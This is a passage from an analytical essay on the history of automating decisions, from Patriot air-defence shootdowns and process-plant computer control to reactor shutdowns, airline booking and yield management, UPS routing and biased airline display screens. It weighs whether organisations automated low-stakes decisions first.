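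The remedies also concerned the advice rather than the authority to fire. Crowe wanted the main display to show plainly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci expected the Navy to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. According to Bode and Watts, a seven-year research project followed and led to changes in the system's interface.

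### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, calculates that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, two out of eleven, hit friendly aircraft. In the other nine, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles.

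Two events are too few to predict the rate in another war, and the percentage leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot did not fire at. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 flights. Even this rare an error was serious, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

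The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into the Tornado accident. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer Patriot's identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

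The Patriot crew could not easily check with anyone else before they launched, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British board found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited for its path to change. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two accounts may measure from different points, but the difference matters. If the crew had a minute, the Army's training led them to use less of it, since it taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

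An attempted safeguard led to the F-18 shootdown. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the automatic mode was still on, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor's sensor found no missile and locked onto the nearby F-18.

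The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that Patriot units often had little information from other air-defence systems. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit the war in Iraq, where crews faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. One of its members was a Robert Everett, presumably the engineer who had helped to leave the firing decision to officers in SAGE almost fifty years earlier.

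The board nevertheless called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. None of the missiles did any damage.

### Operators who became supervisors

Hawley argues that automation had changed the crews' job without the Army noticing. Operators who had once carried out each step of an engagement now supervised a machine that did most of the steps itself, and they had to intervene on the rare occasions when it went wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the crews, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

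The bank employee in the earlier example stopped reviewing payments because too many needed approval. Patriot crews had the opposite problem, because nothing happened for most of a shift. Hawley argues that supervisors need more expertise than ordinary operators, since they must understand the software well enough to recognise an unusual mistake. After the 1991 war, however, the Army assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and trained them less. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated", whatever the official procedure.

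Accident investigations are good evidence of how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it works. If an operator in 2003 recognised that a reported missile was false and stopped the launch, no board of inquiry would have investigated. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses in 1991 but doesn't say how many there were or who prevented the accidents. Calculating a failure rate for supervision would require a record of every false target that crews faced, including the ones they correctly ignored.

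### Whether six seconds is enough for a veto

Bode and Watts think human control over air defence has often become meaningless. Of the 28 systems they examined, several short-range ones reportedly take only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, which leaves a supervisor little time to weigh the decision. They also argue that blaming human error after an accident hides the part design played, and that each new automatic system makes a smaller human role seem normal. They want international law to require that operators understand the system, know the situation and be able to question the machine's choice of target.

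Scharre and Horowitz concede that a supervisor may be too slow to stop a wrong shot. The supervisor can still prevent the next one, if necessary by switching off the equipment by hand. They consider these automated defences essential for surviving a rapid barrage of missiles or rockets. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, agrees that defending against a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because people who insisted on approving each step could be overwhelmed.

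The two sides therefore agree that people cannot approve every shot in such an attack. They disagree about whether watching the machine is enough control to justify using it. Bode and Watts argue persuasively that an official veto can be worthless, and the training of Patriot crews is a good example. Their catalogue is weaker evidence of how armed forces use these systems day to day. It relies partly on manufacturers' publicity, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that users may leave a system's automatic functions switched off.

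The accidents Bode and Watts examine also involve more human decisions than the debate about autonomous weapons might suggest. The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire, and according to the British account, so did the crew that hit the Tornado. Bode and Watts think an Iranian crew probably fired manually at a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, killing 176 people. Nobody has established which mode was in use when a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298. The F-18 shootdown is the only clear case of a system firing when nobody meant it to. But a person who decides to fire may still depend entirely on a machine's mistaken label for the target, as the crew that hit the Tornado did.

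### Taking authority back

The 2003 shootings reversed the growth in Patriot's authority. After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch and trained crews on incidents like those in Iraq. Instructors now teach crews that the system can be wrong and show them how to check its target identifications. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every type of failure.

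The underlying problem persisted after these changes. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team again saw crews hit friendly aircraft in the exercise, along with lost or confused tracks like those of 2003. By 2017 the Army had still not substantially lengthened training, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient.

The Air Force's restriction also carried a risk, because a ballistic missile could hit before the crew got permission to fire. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came during that phase of the war, so nobody found out how many Patriot would have failed to stop under the restriction.

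## Process plants, power grids and reactors in engineering records

Stopping an industrial machine is often a safe choice, while air defence rarely has one. Partly for this reason, engineers fully automated some very dangerous decisions before electronic computers existed.

### Governors and thermostats

Most automatic control in industry works by feedback, in which a device measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The governor that James Watt added to his steam engine in 1788 had two metal balls on arms that spun with the engine. If the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a linkage let in less steam, and the reverse happened if it ran too slowly.

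A room thermostat applies the same idea to heating. A faulty one usually just leaves someone cold, whereas an engine without a working governor could speed up until its flywheel burst. Yet Watt's governor came almost a century before electric room thermostats went on sale in the 1880s. Two devices can't establish a general order, and inventors had built temperature regulators for incubators long before Watt. The governor's timing has an explanation that has little to do with stakes. Watt's engines drove factory machinery, which needed a steady speed, while earlier steam engines mostly pumped water, where varying speed didn't matter much.

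Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, gives the rule that industrial controllers commonly follow. In words, it is:

**valve position = K[e + (total of e over time ÷ T₁) + T₂ × (rate of change of e)] + starting position**

Here e is the gap between the target and the measurement, and engineers usually set K, T₁ and T₂ by trial and error. Suppose a tank should be at 80°C but is at 76°C. The first term opens the steam valve in proportion to the gap. The second opens it further the longer the gap lasts, and the third reduces the opening if the gap is already closing quickly. The rule has no term for the harm a wrong temperature would do, so the same controller could serve a vat of dye or a vessel of explosive gas. Until the late 1950s, most controllers ran on air pressure, which according to Smith made them safer than electronics where explosive gases might be present.

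### From recording measurements to moving valves

Machines were already moving many of the valves when process plants began using computers in the 1950s. Operators chose the targets, and computers took over that job in stages.

Oil and chemical companies began to use digital equipment widely in 1954, according to *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959). These first machines, called data loggers, only recorded measurements and did simple calculations. Little could go wrong, but the loggers seldom paid for themselves in working plants because they didn't improve production.

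The next stage was an advisory system. In early 1956 engineers connected a DuPont chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer calculated yields and losses from about ten measurements, and operators could use the results while the process was still running. Later computers changed the controllers' targets themselves, which engineers call supervisory control. The last stage was direct digital control, in which the computer replaced the controllers and moved the valves.

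Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, combined these last two stages in March 1959. An RW-300 computer took over a unit that used a catalyst to join small gas molecules into larger ones. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, calls it the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The system took 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five directly controlled the valves that fed the reactor, and nine changed the targets of ordinary controllers. Engineers say such a computer "closes the loop", because its calculations change the process without an operator in between.

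These stages look like the cautious approach that the stakes-first principle recommends, at least within a single plant. Freilich reports that some advisory computers could begin to set the controllers automatically once engineers had enough data and confidence. But the advisory stage also had a technical purpose. Companies often didn't know the equations that connected temperatures and flows to yield, and needed the computer's records to work them out. Those companies could not have started with automatic control even if they had been willing to take the risk.

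### Which plants got computers first

The early computers went to plants where small, frequent adjustments were valuable. At Monsanto's ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana, for example, output depended on how much gas the compressors could handle, which varied with the weather and the condition of the engines. Two engineers quoted in Laspe's *On Stream Computers* said that operators had made large adjustments to the flow only several times a shift at best, while the computer adjusted it every eight minutes, or 60 times in an eight-hour shift.

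Smith lists three features of plants where supervisory control was likely to pay for itself: a large output, a process too complicated for operators to judge consistently, and frequent changes in conditions or prices. The list does not include low stakes. Stout and Hiestand (1968), in *Process Computers and Chemical Engineering Education*, similarly argue that the computer is justified because it can keep adjusting a plant as materials, equipment and markets change.

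In 1982 Texaco's Los Angeles refinery had to choose which unit to modernise first. *Delayed coking unit*, a conference paper about the project, explains that the refinery started with its coking unit because it had the poorest quality of control. The unit heats the heaviest residue of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke, so mistakes there could cause harm. This is only one case, but it helps distinguish low stakes from other explanations because the company had several units to choose from and gave its reason.

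Early direct digital control also did not move slowly from harmless uses to dangerous ones. Monsanto tried it for three months in 1962 on a unit making ethylene, a flammable gas. ICI began using it that November at a soda ash works in Fleetwood, England, where a Ferranti Argus computer handled 98 control loops. Our Computer Heritage, a history project, lists an April 1963 delivery of the same model to control a 200-megawatt boiler and turbine at a power station. Ferranti had developed the Argus from a computer for a guided missile, and the Royal Air Force used it in another missile system.

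### Savings and fallbacks

Few published sources say how much money these systems saved. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* credits the Port Arthur system with greater efficiency and lower catalyst costs but gives no figures. Laspe, who worked for the company that supplied the RW-300, treats Monsanto's financial results as confidential. Bullerdiek and Hobbs (1995) give a later figure in *Advanced Controls Pay Out in 6 Weeks at Texas Refinery*. An audit found that Marathon Oil's new controls paid for themselves in six weeks, mainly by producing more of the valuable products. This result may not be typical, since Hobbs worked for a control company and a disappointing project would have been a less attractive subject for an article.

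Smith mentions "a few outright failures" without naming them. Engineering papers of the period describe equipment in detail but rarely record how often operators switched the computer off or corrected it. Even basic facts about a famous plant can be uncertain. Bennett writes that the Fleetwood system ran for three years, while the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* entry gives its dates as 1962 to 1969.

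The papers contain much more about what happened when a computer broke down. Operators carried on as before if an advisory computer failed. When a supervisory computer failed, the ordinary controllers kept using the last targets it had given them. This was usually good enough because, as Freilich explains, conditions at that level changed over minutes or hours, so an operator had time to take over.

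Direct digital control was harder to back up because the computer had replaced the controllers. Engineers usually designed the valves to stay in their last positions if the computer failed, but this helped only while those positions suited the process. Many plants therefore kept conventional controllers for the most important loops. Some kept a complete set, which, according to Smith, cancelled the expected savings on equipment.

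A users' workshop decided that a computer for this job should work 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of failure a year. The computers in SAGE, the air defence network, had already achieved that, but Bennett puts their cost at $30 million each. Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, likewise write that engineers had fairly well established the idea by the early 1950s but had to wait for small, reliable machines.

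By 1981 International Paper was confident enough to open a mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual backup. Richardson (2011) recalls in *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* that the mill had duplicate computers and shut down if they failed. A shutdown was expensive but an acceptable fallback for a paper mill.

### Relays and control rods

Machines built only to stop something are older than computer control. When a tree or lightning hits a power line, a very large current can flow to the ground. The current can start fires, destroy equipment and, if it lasts more than a few tenths of a second on a major line, make power stations fall out of step with each other. Since the early twentieth century, power companies have used protective relays, which measure the current and make a circuit breaker disconnect the line if the current passes a set limit. Fuses, which break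 a circuit by melting, are older still.

Engineers also have to stop one fault from disconnecting a whole city. They often do this by giving relays different delays. The relay nearest the fault acts first, and one further back acts as a backup if the fault is still there after a short wait.

Nuclear reactors had automatic shutdown from the start. Chicago Pile-1, which produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, had a safety rod that would shoot into the pile if the radiation passed a set level. A physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding another rod in case the automatic one failed. On the morning of the experiment, the automatic rod shot in when nothing was wrong, because someone had set the level too low.

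In many later reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If instruments detect a dangerous condition, the system cuts the current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, so they don't need electricity to stop the reaction. The following times are typical of modern equipment, and early relays were often slower.

| Event | Typical time |
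|---|---|
| Relay and breaker disconnect a faulty major power line | about 0.1 seconds |
| Person presses a button when an expected light comes on | about 0.25 seconds |
| Control rods fall into a pressurised-water reactor | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Time designers allow before operators must act in a reactor accident | often 10 to 30 minutes |

Designers allow an operator facing dozens of alarms much longer than the person in the second row, who already knows what the light means, because the operator must first work out what has happened. A faulty power line leaves too little time even for someone who knows exactly what to do.

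### Why a simple rule was good enough

Relays and reactor shutdown systems were acceptable partly because they have what engineers call a safe default, an action that usually does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. The need for speed would not have been enough by itself, since a missile battery also has to act quickly but may hit an airliner.

Let F be the cost of a needless shutdown and M the cost of missing a necessary one. If shutting down would prevent the accident, it is worth doing whenever

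**probability of a real emergency > F ÷ (F + M)**

Suppose that a needless reactor shutdown costs $1 million in lost electricity and failing to shut down in an emergency costs $10 billion. The machine should shut the reactor down if the chance of a real emergency is more than about 1 in 10,000. A crude rule such as "stop if the temperature passes this limit" is enough, even if it doesn't diagnose the problem, and engineers can write that rule without a computer. If both errors are equally bad, as they might be when a crew can't tell an airliner from an attacker, the threshold is 50%, and the machine needs to identify the target much more reliably.

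Engineers can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies by using several sensors. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of each error. If the reactor shuts down only when at least two sensors signal an emergency, each error happens about 0.03% of the time. This holds only if the sensors fail independently, which they don't if a technician has set all three wrongly.

Engineering records are better evidence of the disruption automatic shutdowns cause than of the harm they prevent. Operators can count needless shutdowns because each one interrupts production and someone has to explain it. Prevented accidents are much harder to count, since nobody can be sure what would have happened without the shutdown.

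### The stakes of the situation and the stakes of an error

One could argue that these cases still fit the idea that people automate low-stakes decisions first. On this view, the decision is low-stakes even though the situation is dangerous, because the machine can only stop things, and stopping them by mistake does little harm.

This leaves out the error of failing to act, which does serious harm when a relay does not respond to a real fault. The defender could answer that a failed relay leaves people no worse off than if nobody had installed it. That may be true at first, but once engineers trust automatic protection, they design and run the equipment assuming that it works. Reactor designers, like aircraft makers, must satisfy a regulator before anyone can use their product, and no regulator would now accept a power reactor that relied on an operator to notice every emergency in time.

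The distinction also suggests that machines should be allowed to stop things before they are allowed to start them. Reactors fit this pattern well, since people still controlled start-up when shutdown was automatic. Power lines fit it less well. By the mid-twentieth century, power companies were using reclosers, which disconnect a line and then reconnect it automatically. At least 80% of faults on overhead lines are temporary, so reconnecting usually restores the supply without a crew. But reconnecting a line that has fallen to the ground can electrocute someone or start a fire, and some Californian power companies turn automatic reclosing off when the fire risk is high. The number of faults and the cost of sending crews seem to explain this automation better than low stakes do.

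The distinction explains why engineers could tolerate crude machines in dangerous places, but not why they wanted them. Hardly anyone would buy a device that stopped a music box whenever it played out of tune, even though a needless stop would do no harm. Relays and shutdown systems were worth buying because a missed emergency could be disastrous. High stakes were therefore a reason to automate these decisions early, provided that stopping did little harm.

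### When stopping causes the damage

Shutting down a reactor is not always safe. Radioactive material in the reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically after the earthquake of March 2011. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators that should have powered their cooling, and three cores melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, the shutdown helped cause the disaster because the control rods had graphite sections that briefly increased the reaction in part of the core as the rods went in.

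The harm from a needless disconnection on a power grid depends on how much power the other lines are carrying. On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines taking power from a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls towards Toronto. The line had no fault, but it was carrying slightly more power than the relay's limit, which engineers had set when demand was lower. Its load moved to the other four lines, and their relays disconnected them within seconds. The power then surged into New York State, and the failure spread until about 30 million people had no electricity.

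Each relay operated as its engineers had set it. Disconnecting any one of the lines on a quiet night might have caused no trouble, but a relay that measures only its own line can't detect conditions on the rest of the grid. An operator who could see the whole grid would have had only seconds to respond. Relays again disconnected overloaded but undamaged lines in the North American blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people. As the grid became unstable, nine American reactors shut down automatically as a protective measure, which worsened the shortage of electricity.

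## Airlines and logistics in the companies' own accounts

Caterers and airlines began using computers to make ordering and booking decisions in the 1950s, at about the same time as oil refineries adopted them. A mistake usually meant stale bread or an annoyed passenger, so the stakes-first principle should explain these fields better than it explains missile defence. Companies also published their savings, which engineers at process plants seldom did, but nearly all the figures come from the people who built the systems.

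### Standing orders at the Lyons teashops

J. Lyons & Co., a British catering company, built its own computer, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office), and began running office work on it in 1951. By the mid-1950s LEO was processing orders from more than 150 London teashops.

David Caminer, who planned the job, first visited teashops and asked the manageresses how they worked. According to the Centre for Computing History's *L2 Teashop Orders Job Requirements (Revised Draft)*, he then gave each shop a standard order, which Lyons delivered unless the manageress phoned to change it. She often did, for instance when the weather turned hot. LEO then placed orders with the production departments and prepared the packing lists.

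This fits the stakes-first principle well. A shop that ordered too many rolls lost a little money, the manageress knew by closing time whether the order had been right, and she could change the next one. Lyons also prepared for the computer to fail. *Tea Blending* (1954), from the same archive, sets out how staff would keep another LEO job going on paper forms.

But the job was also repetitive and took up a lot of clerks' time. The earliest papers in another archive file, *L2 Teashop Orders*, deal with how much Lyons saved by using LEO. According to the University of Warwick, LEO handled orders, invoices and payrolls in a fraction of the time clerks had needed. Cost and volume therefore explain the choice at least as well as low stakes.

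Each shop's standard order set the number of rolls, and the manageress corrected it. LEO did not forecast sales. The main change in authority was that an order now went out if she did nothing.

### Selling each seat only once

In the 1930s an American Airlines agent who wanted to sell a seat had to phone the office that kept the card for that flight. A clerk walked to a filing cabinet, looked at the card and told the agent whether any seats were left. If the flight was full, the clerk went back for another card.

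American partly automated this check in 1946 with the Reservisor, an electrical board in its Boston office that showed which flights had space. After a year the office was handling 200 more passengers a day with 20 fewer operators. *Reservisor Airline Reservation System* notes that a yes-or-no machine was suited to checking whether a seat was available. Recording who had bought the seat was harder, and staff still did much of it by hand. According to *Airline Reservations*, about 8% of American's reservations contained errors, the lowest rate in the industry.

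Jets made the problem more urgent. The Boeing 707s that American ordered in the 1950s had 112 seats instead of about 80 and could make almost twice as many flights a day, so each aircraft could carry well over twice as many passengers a day. American and IBM built Sabre, a central computer system that stored both seat counts and passengers' details. Sabre, now a separate company, puts the cost at almost $40 million and 400 person-years of work. The system was fully operational in 1964 and processed 84,000 telephone transactions a day. IBM's *Sabre* says that it cut the average time to process a reservation from 90 minutes to several seconds.

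Sabre automated the decision of whether an agent could sell a particular seat. Customers still chose their flights. The computer compared the number of seats sold with a limit and accepted or refused each sale without human approval. Staff could write this rule in one line. If two people had bought the same seat, staff could usually put one of them on another flight. These low stakes made mistakes tolerable, but American spent $40 million on Sabre because its clerks could not keep up.

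Sabre's technology came from a field with much higher stakes. IBM had worked on the SAGE air-defence network, which also collected information from distant places over telephone lines and updated it immediately. Blair Smith, the IBM salesman who started the Sabre project with American's president, called SAGE "the only precedent we had". IBM therefore worked on air defence before airline seats, the opposite of the order we would expect if organisations had learned to use computers on low-stakes work first. However, IBM reused SAGE's means of handling data, and SAGE had left the decision to attack with officers.

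### How many cheap seats to sell

Sabre could count seats, but people still had to decide how many to sell at a discount. That decision mattered much more after American introduced its Super Saver fares in 1977 and Congress deregulated airlines the following year. Holidaymakers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late and pay more. An airline can sell so many discounted seats that it must turn business travellers away, or so few that it flies with empty seats.

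Airlines solve this problem with yield management. A computer uses past bookings to forecast how many people will want each type of fare. It then holds some seats for passengers who book late and pay high fares, and lets agents sell the rest at a discount. It also sells more tickets than there are seats, because some passengers won't turn up. As bookings arrive, it updates the forecasts and limits.

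Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, published a simple rule for protecting seats in 1972. The airline should sell a seat at the cheap fare if

**cheap fare ≥ full fare × probability that the protected seat would sell at full fare**

Suppose a flight has 100 seats, the full fare is $400 and the cheap fare is $150. The airline expects about 20 full-fare passengers but is unsure of the exact number. The following probabilities are invented.

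| Protected seat | Chance of selling it at full fare | Expected revenue from protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 93% | $372 |
| 20th | 53% | $212 |
| 22nd | 42% | $168 |
| 23rd | 36% | $144 |
| 30th | 9% | $36 |

Protecting the 22nd seat is worth more than the $150 the airline could get for it now, but protecting the 23rd is worth less. The airline should protect 22 seats and sell up to 78 at the cheap fare. It protects more seats than the 20 full-fare passengers it expects would fill, because turning one away costs it $250, while an empty protected seat costs it $150.

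Overbooking involves a similar calculation. Suppose one more booking earns $150 if there is room on the aircraft, but causes a loss of $600 if someone has to stay behind. The extra booking is worth taking if the chance of leaving someone behind is below 20%. If the airline pays only $100 of that loss and the stranded passenger bears the other $500, the airline profits from the booking as long as that chance is below 60%.

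Each of these decisions has low stakes, but a single one can be hard to verify. If a protected seat flies empty, the airline may still have been right to protect it, given the odds. The airline learns much more from thousands of past flights. Even those records are incomplete, because a caller who hears that no cheap seats are left may hang up, leaving no record of the request. Yield management therefore fits the outcome-feedback explanation better than the idea that easily checked decisions were automated first.

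American Airlines began researching yield management in the early 1960s. The problem was too large to solve at once, so the airline split it into three parts: overbooking, discount allocation, and traffic management, which balances local passengers against those making connections. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992) report in *Yield Management at American Airlines* that yield management brought in $1.4 billion over three years and that American expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year from then on.

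Some of that money probably came at rivals' expense. A course page from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Donald Burr, the head of the discount airline PEOPLExpress, who said his airline went from being profitable to losing $50 million a month after American introduced its Ultimate Super Saver fares. PEOPLExpress had also been expanding very quickly, so American's fares may not have been the only cause of its losses.

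Airlines' analysts can usually override a yield management system by changing a forecast or a limit. They might do this before a football final, when the booking history for an ordinary weekend would be misleading. But they can't review every flight. An airline with 1,000 flights a day that sells tickets 300 days ahead has 300,000 departures on sale. If 100 analysts each reviewed 50 a day, they would need 60 days to get through them all once. Most of the computer's limits must therefore stand without review, so the system is human-supervised automation at most.

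### Crews for a month of flights

Airlines also used computers to plan their crews' work. A crew pairing is a series of flights that starts and ends at the crew's home base, usually over two or three days. The airline needs a set of pairings that covers every flight at the lowest cost while obeying union agreements and the aviation regulator's rules on working hours.

Suppose an airline has to cover four flights, and only four pairings satisfy the rules. The costs are invented and include hotels and pay for waiting.

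| Pairing | Flights covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | $2,000 |
| B | 3 and 4 | $5,000 |
| C | 1 and 3 | $3,000 |
| D | 2 and 4 | $3,000 |

A planner who starts with the cheapest pairing, A, then has to use B, for a total of $7,000, while C and D together cost $6,000. This is easy to see with four flights, but a large airline has thousands of flights and far too many possible pairings for a person to compare.

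Anbil and colleagues (1991), in *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*, report that American's program saved more than $20 million a year. That was about 1.5% of American's spending on crews, which was about $1.3 billion a year according to an account quoted in a University of Washington lecture slide, *Big Bucks!*. Crews cost airlines more than anything except fuel, so even a small percentage was a lot of money. The savings may understate the benefit of using computers at all, because American's 1989 estimate of $18 million compared the program with its previous method of listing possible pairings, not with a planner working alone.

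Planners had good reasons to keep making the final decision for longer than booking agents did. A caller wants to know immediately whether a seat is available, while an airline prepares a crew schedule once a month and has time to correct it. Planners may also know that a connection often goes wrong in winter, even if it satisfies every written rule. These reasons have more to do with time and how fully the rules can be written down than with stakes. But low stakes can also explain the difference, because one monthly plan at American committed over $100 million of crew costs, while one seat sale involved a few hundred dollars.

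### From teashop orders to delivery routes

The parcel company UPS took much longer to automate the order of its drivers' deliveries, although a wrong decision usually did little harm. A bad route might waste fuel or make a parcel late, and the driver could notice and change it. UPS had used operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, since the 1950s, but it did not test its routing system, ORION, on working drivers until 2008, more than fifty years after LEO began handling the teashops' orders.

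The two decisions have similar stakes, so something else must explain most of the gap. Part of the reason is that routes are much harder to calculate. Ten stops can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and a UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops. UPS also didn't know exactly which parcels were in a van until staff had finished loading it, when the driver was ready to leave.

Written rules were another obstacle. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version of the company's routing system failed. Its routes looked cheaper, but a team that followed them in a car concluded that drivers could not use them. The routes changed too much from day to day and ignored how staff had loaded the van. Some had drivers deliver parcels late in the day to businesses that expected them in the morning. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS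 halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea could work.

After a century of deliveries, UPS had few rules that defined a good route. Drivers knew to avoid a school when the children were leaving, for instance, but the routing program didn't account for this. The team spent months building routes by hand to find out what made them practical. It then made the program stay close to the familiar route and penalize left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

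UPS introduced the system carefully, starting with about 20 drivers at one centre in York, Pennsylvania. It reached 268 drivers in 2010 and 7,150 in 2013, and was due to reach all 55,000 in the United States by the end of 2016. Each centre had to show better results for at least two weeks before the installation team moved on. This gradual approach fits the stakes-first principle, except that UPS was extending the same type of decision to more places instead of moving to decisions with higher stakes.

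UPS also chose to automate routes while planners kept assigning parcels to vans with the help of an older computer system. According to Holland and colleagues, changing both at once would have disrupted operations too much and made staff less likely to accept the system. UPS was cautious about how much change people could absorb rather than about the harm from a wrong route.

The financial case depended on volume. One wasted minute a day for every driver costs UPS $15 million a year, or roughly a dollar per driver per working day. At first, the team needed 17 days to prepare each route, much of it spent correcting maps. At that rate, 55,000 routes would have taken 935,000 days of work, and the team struggled to justify the cost. Better tools cut the time to six days per route, or 330,000 days in total, and managers became much more interested.

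ORION's authority over drivers is less clear. Holland and colleagues write that UPS requires drivers to follow its routes after training. But Jack Levis, who led the project, told Transport Topics that drivers could depart from the planned order, for example to make an extra stop when ahead of schedule. He also said they could do some things ORION couldn't. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than the program, but they don't report how often drivers override it.

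### Savings reported by the builders

ORION cost $295 million to build and install, and UPS calculated that the system had saved $320 million by December 2015. The better-known figure of $300 million to $400 million a year was a forecast of savings once every driver used it. A finance unit separate from the project team checked the estimates, which makes them more credible, but that unit was still part of UPS.

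Holland and colleagues, all UPS employees, wrote their paper for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for operations research. INFORMS (2016), the professional society that runs the award, describes a "dramatic video" of executives and drivers praising ORION at the presentation. American's yield management team won the same prize in 1991, according to *Ross Darrow*, INFORMS's profile of one of its members. American also had a commercial reason to advertise its crew-planning program, which it sold to ten other airlines and a railway.

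A prize for successful projects has few entries about systems that companies abandoned. Ryan (2000) hints at these missing failures in *Optimization Earns Its Wings*. When he offered to plan Air New Zealand's crews by computer in the early 1980s, a manager said he knew of larger airlines that had tried and failed. Ryan had heard the same stories, but only as industry gossip, not as published results. A better-documented failure is Confirm, a booking system that American's parent company began in 1988 with two hotel chains and a car-rental firm. The partners had budgeted $55 million, but the project collapsed in 1992 and they ended up in court.

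These papers are still useful evidence of why companies wanted the systems, since managers had to justify the spending, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such projects succeed. If low-stakes projects failed and went unreported while a few very profitable ones won prizes, the published record would overstate how reliably savings predicted what companies automated.

### Whose flight comes first on the screen

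American Airlines began putting Sabre terminals in travel agents' offices in 1976. Agents could see several airlines' flights on one screen, but American decided how to sort them. United and other airlines built similar systems. By 1985, American's system served 43% of U.S. travel agencies, measured by revenue, and United's served 27%.

*United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, explains how an airline could favour its own flights. Suppose a customer wants to leave Denver for New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's computer adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, sorts it as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still shows the real times, so an attentive agent can choose Frontier. But the screen has room for only eight flights, and enough penalties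 push a rival's flight to the next screen, which a busy agent may never open.

The stakes for the passenger in this example are tiny, since they leave 25 minutes later and may not care. But the airlines that owned the systems earned millions of dollars from the extra bookings, at their competitors' expense. The agent officially made every choice, but the order of the list could change which airline got the sale. Other cases were worse for passengers. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) write in *Auditing Algorithms* that the first flight on American's list was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

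Travel agents and competitors noticed and complained to Congress, where Robert Crandall, American's president, openly defended the practice. He testified that displaying American's flights first, and gaining market share as a result, was the "competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues paraphrase him as asking why anyone would build an expensive algorithm if they weren't allowed to bias it. Crandall's explanation fits only the version of Sabre that travel agents used. American had built the original more than a decade earlier to handle its own bookings.

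The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated U.S. airlines, banned biased displays in a rule that took effect in November 1984, eight years after the first agents got terminals. The rule also barred the systems' owners from charging rival airlines different fees for the same service. Sandvig and colleagues add that airlines had to tell anyone who asked which criteria their systems used to sort flights and how much each one counted. United challenged the rule, but the Seventh Circuit upheld it.

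GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the rule had reduced the owners' extra revenue, but rivals said that bias persisted. The auditors lacked the data to determine how much the owners were still earning from that bias. In 1988 Texas Air, which owned Continental and Eastern, accused American and United of giving agents unreliable information about other airlines' flights, the Los Angeles Times reported.

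The Department of Justice later judged that the rules against display bias appeared to have achieved their goals but that several other rules had failed to reduce the systems' market power. By then, travellers could compare and book flights on the internet. The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and kept the ban on biased displays for another six months.

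## Algorithmic and high-frequency trading in market data

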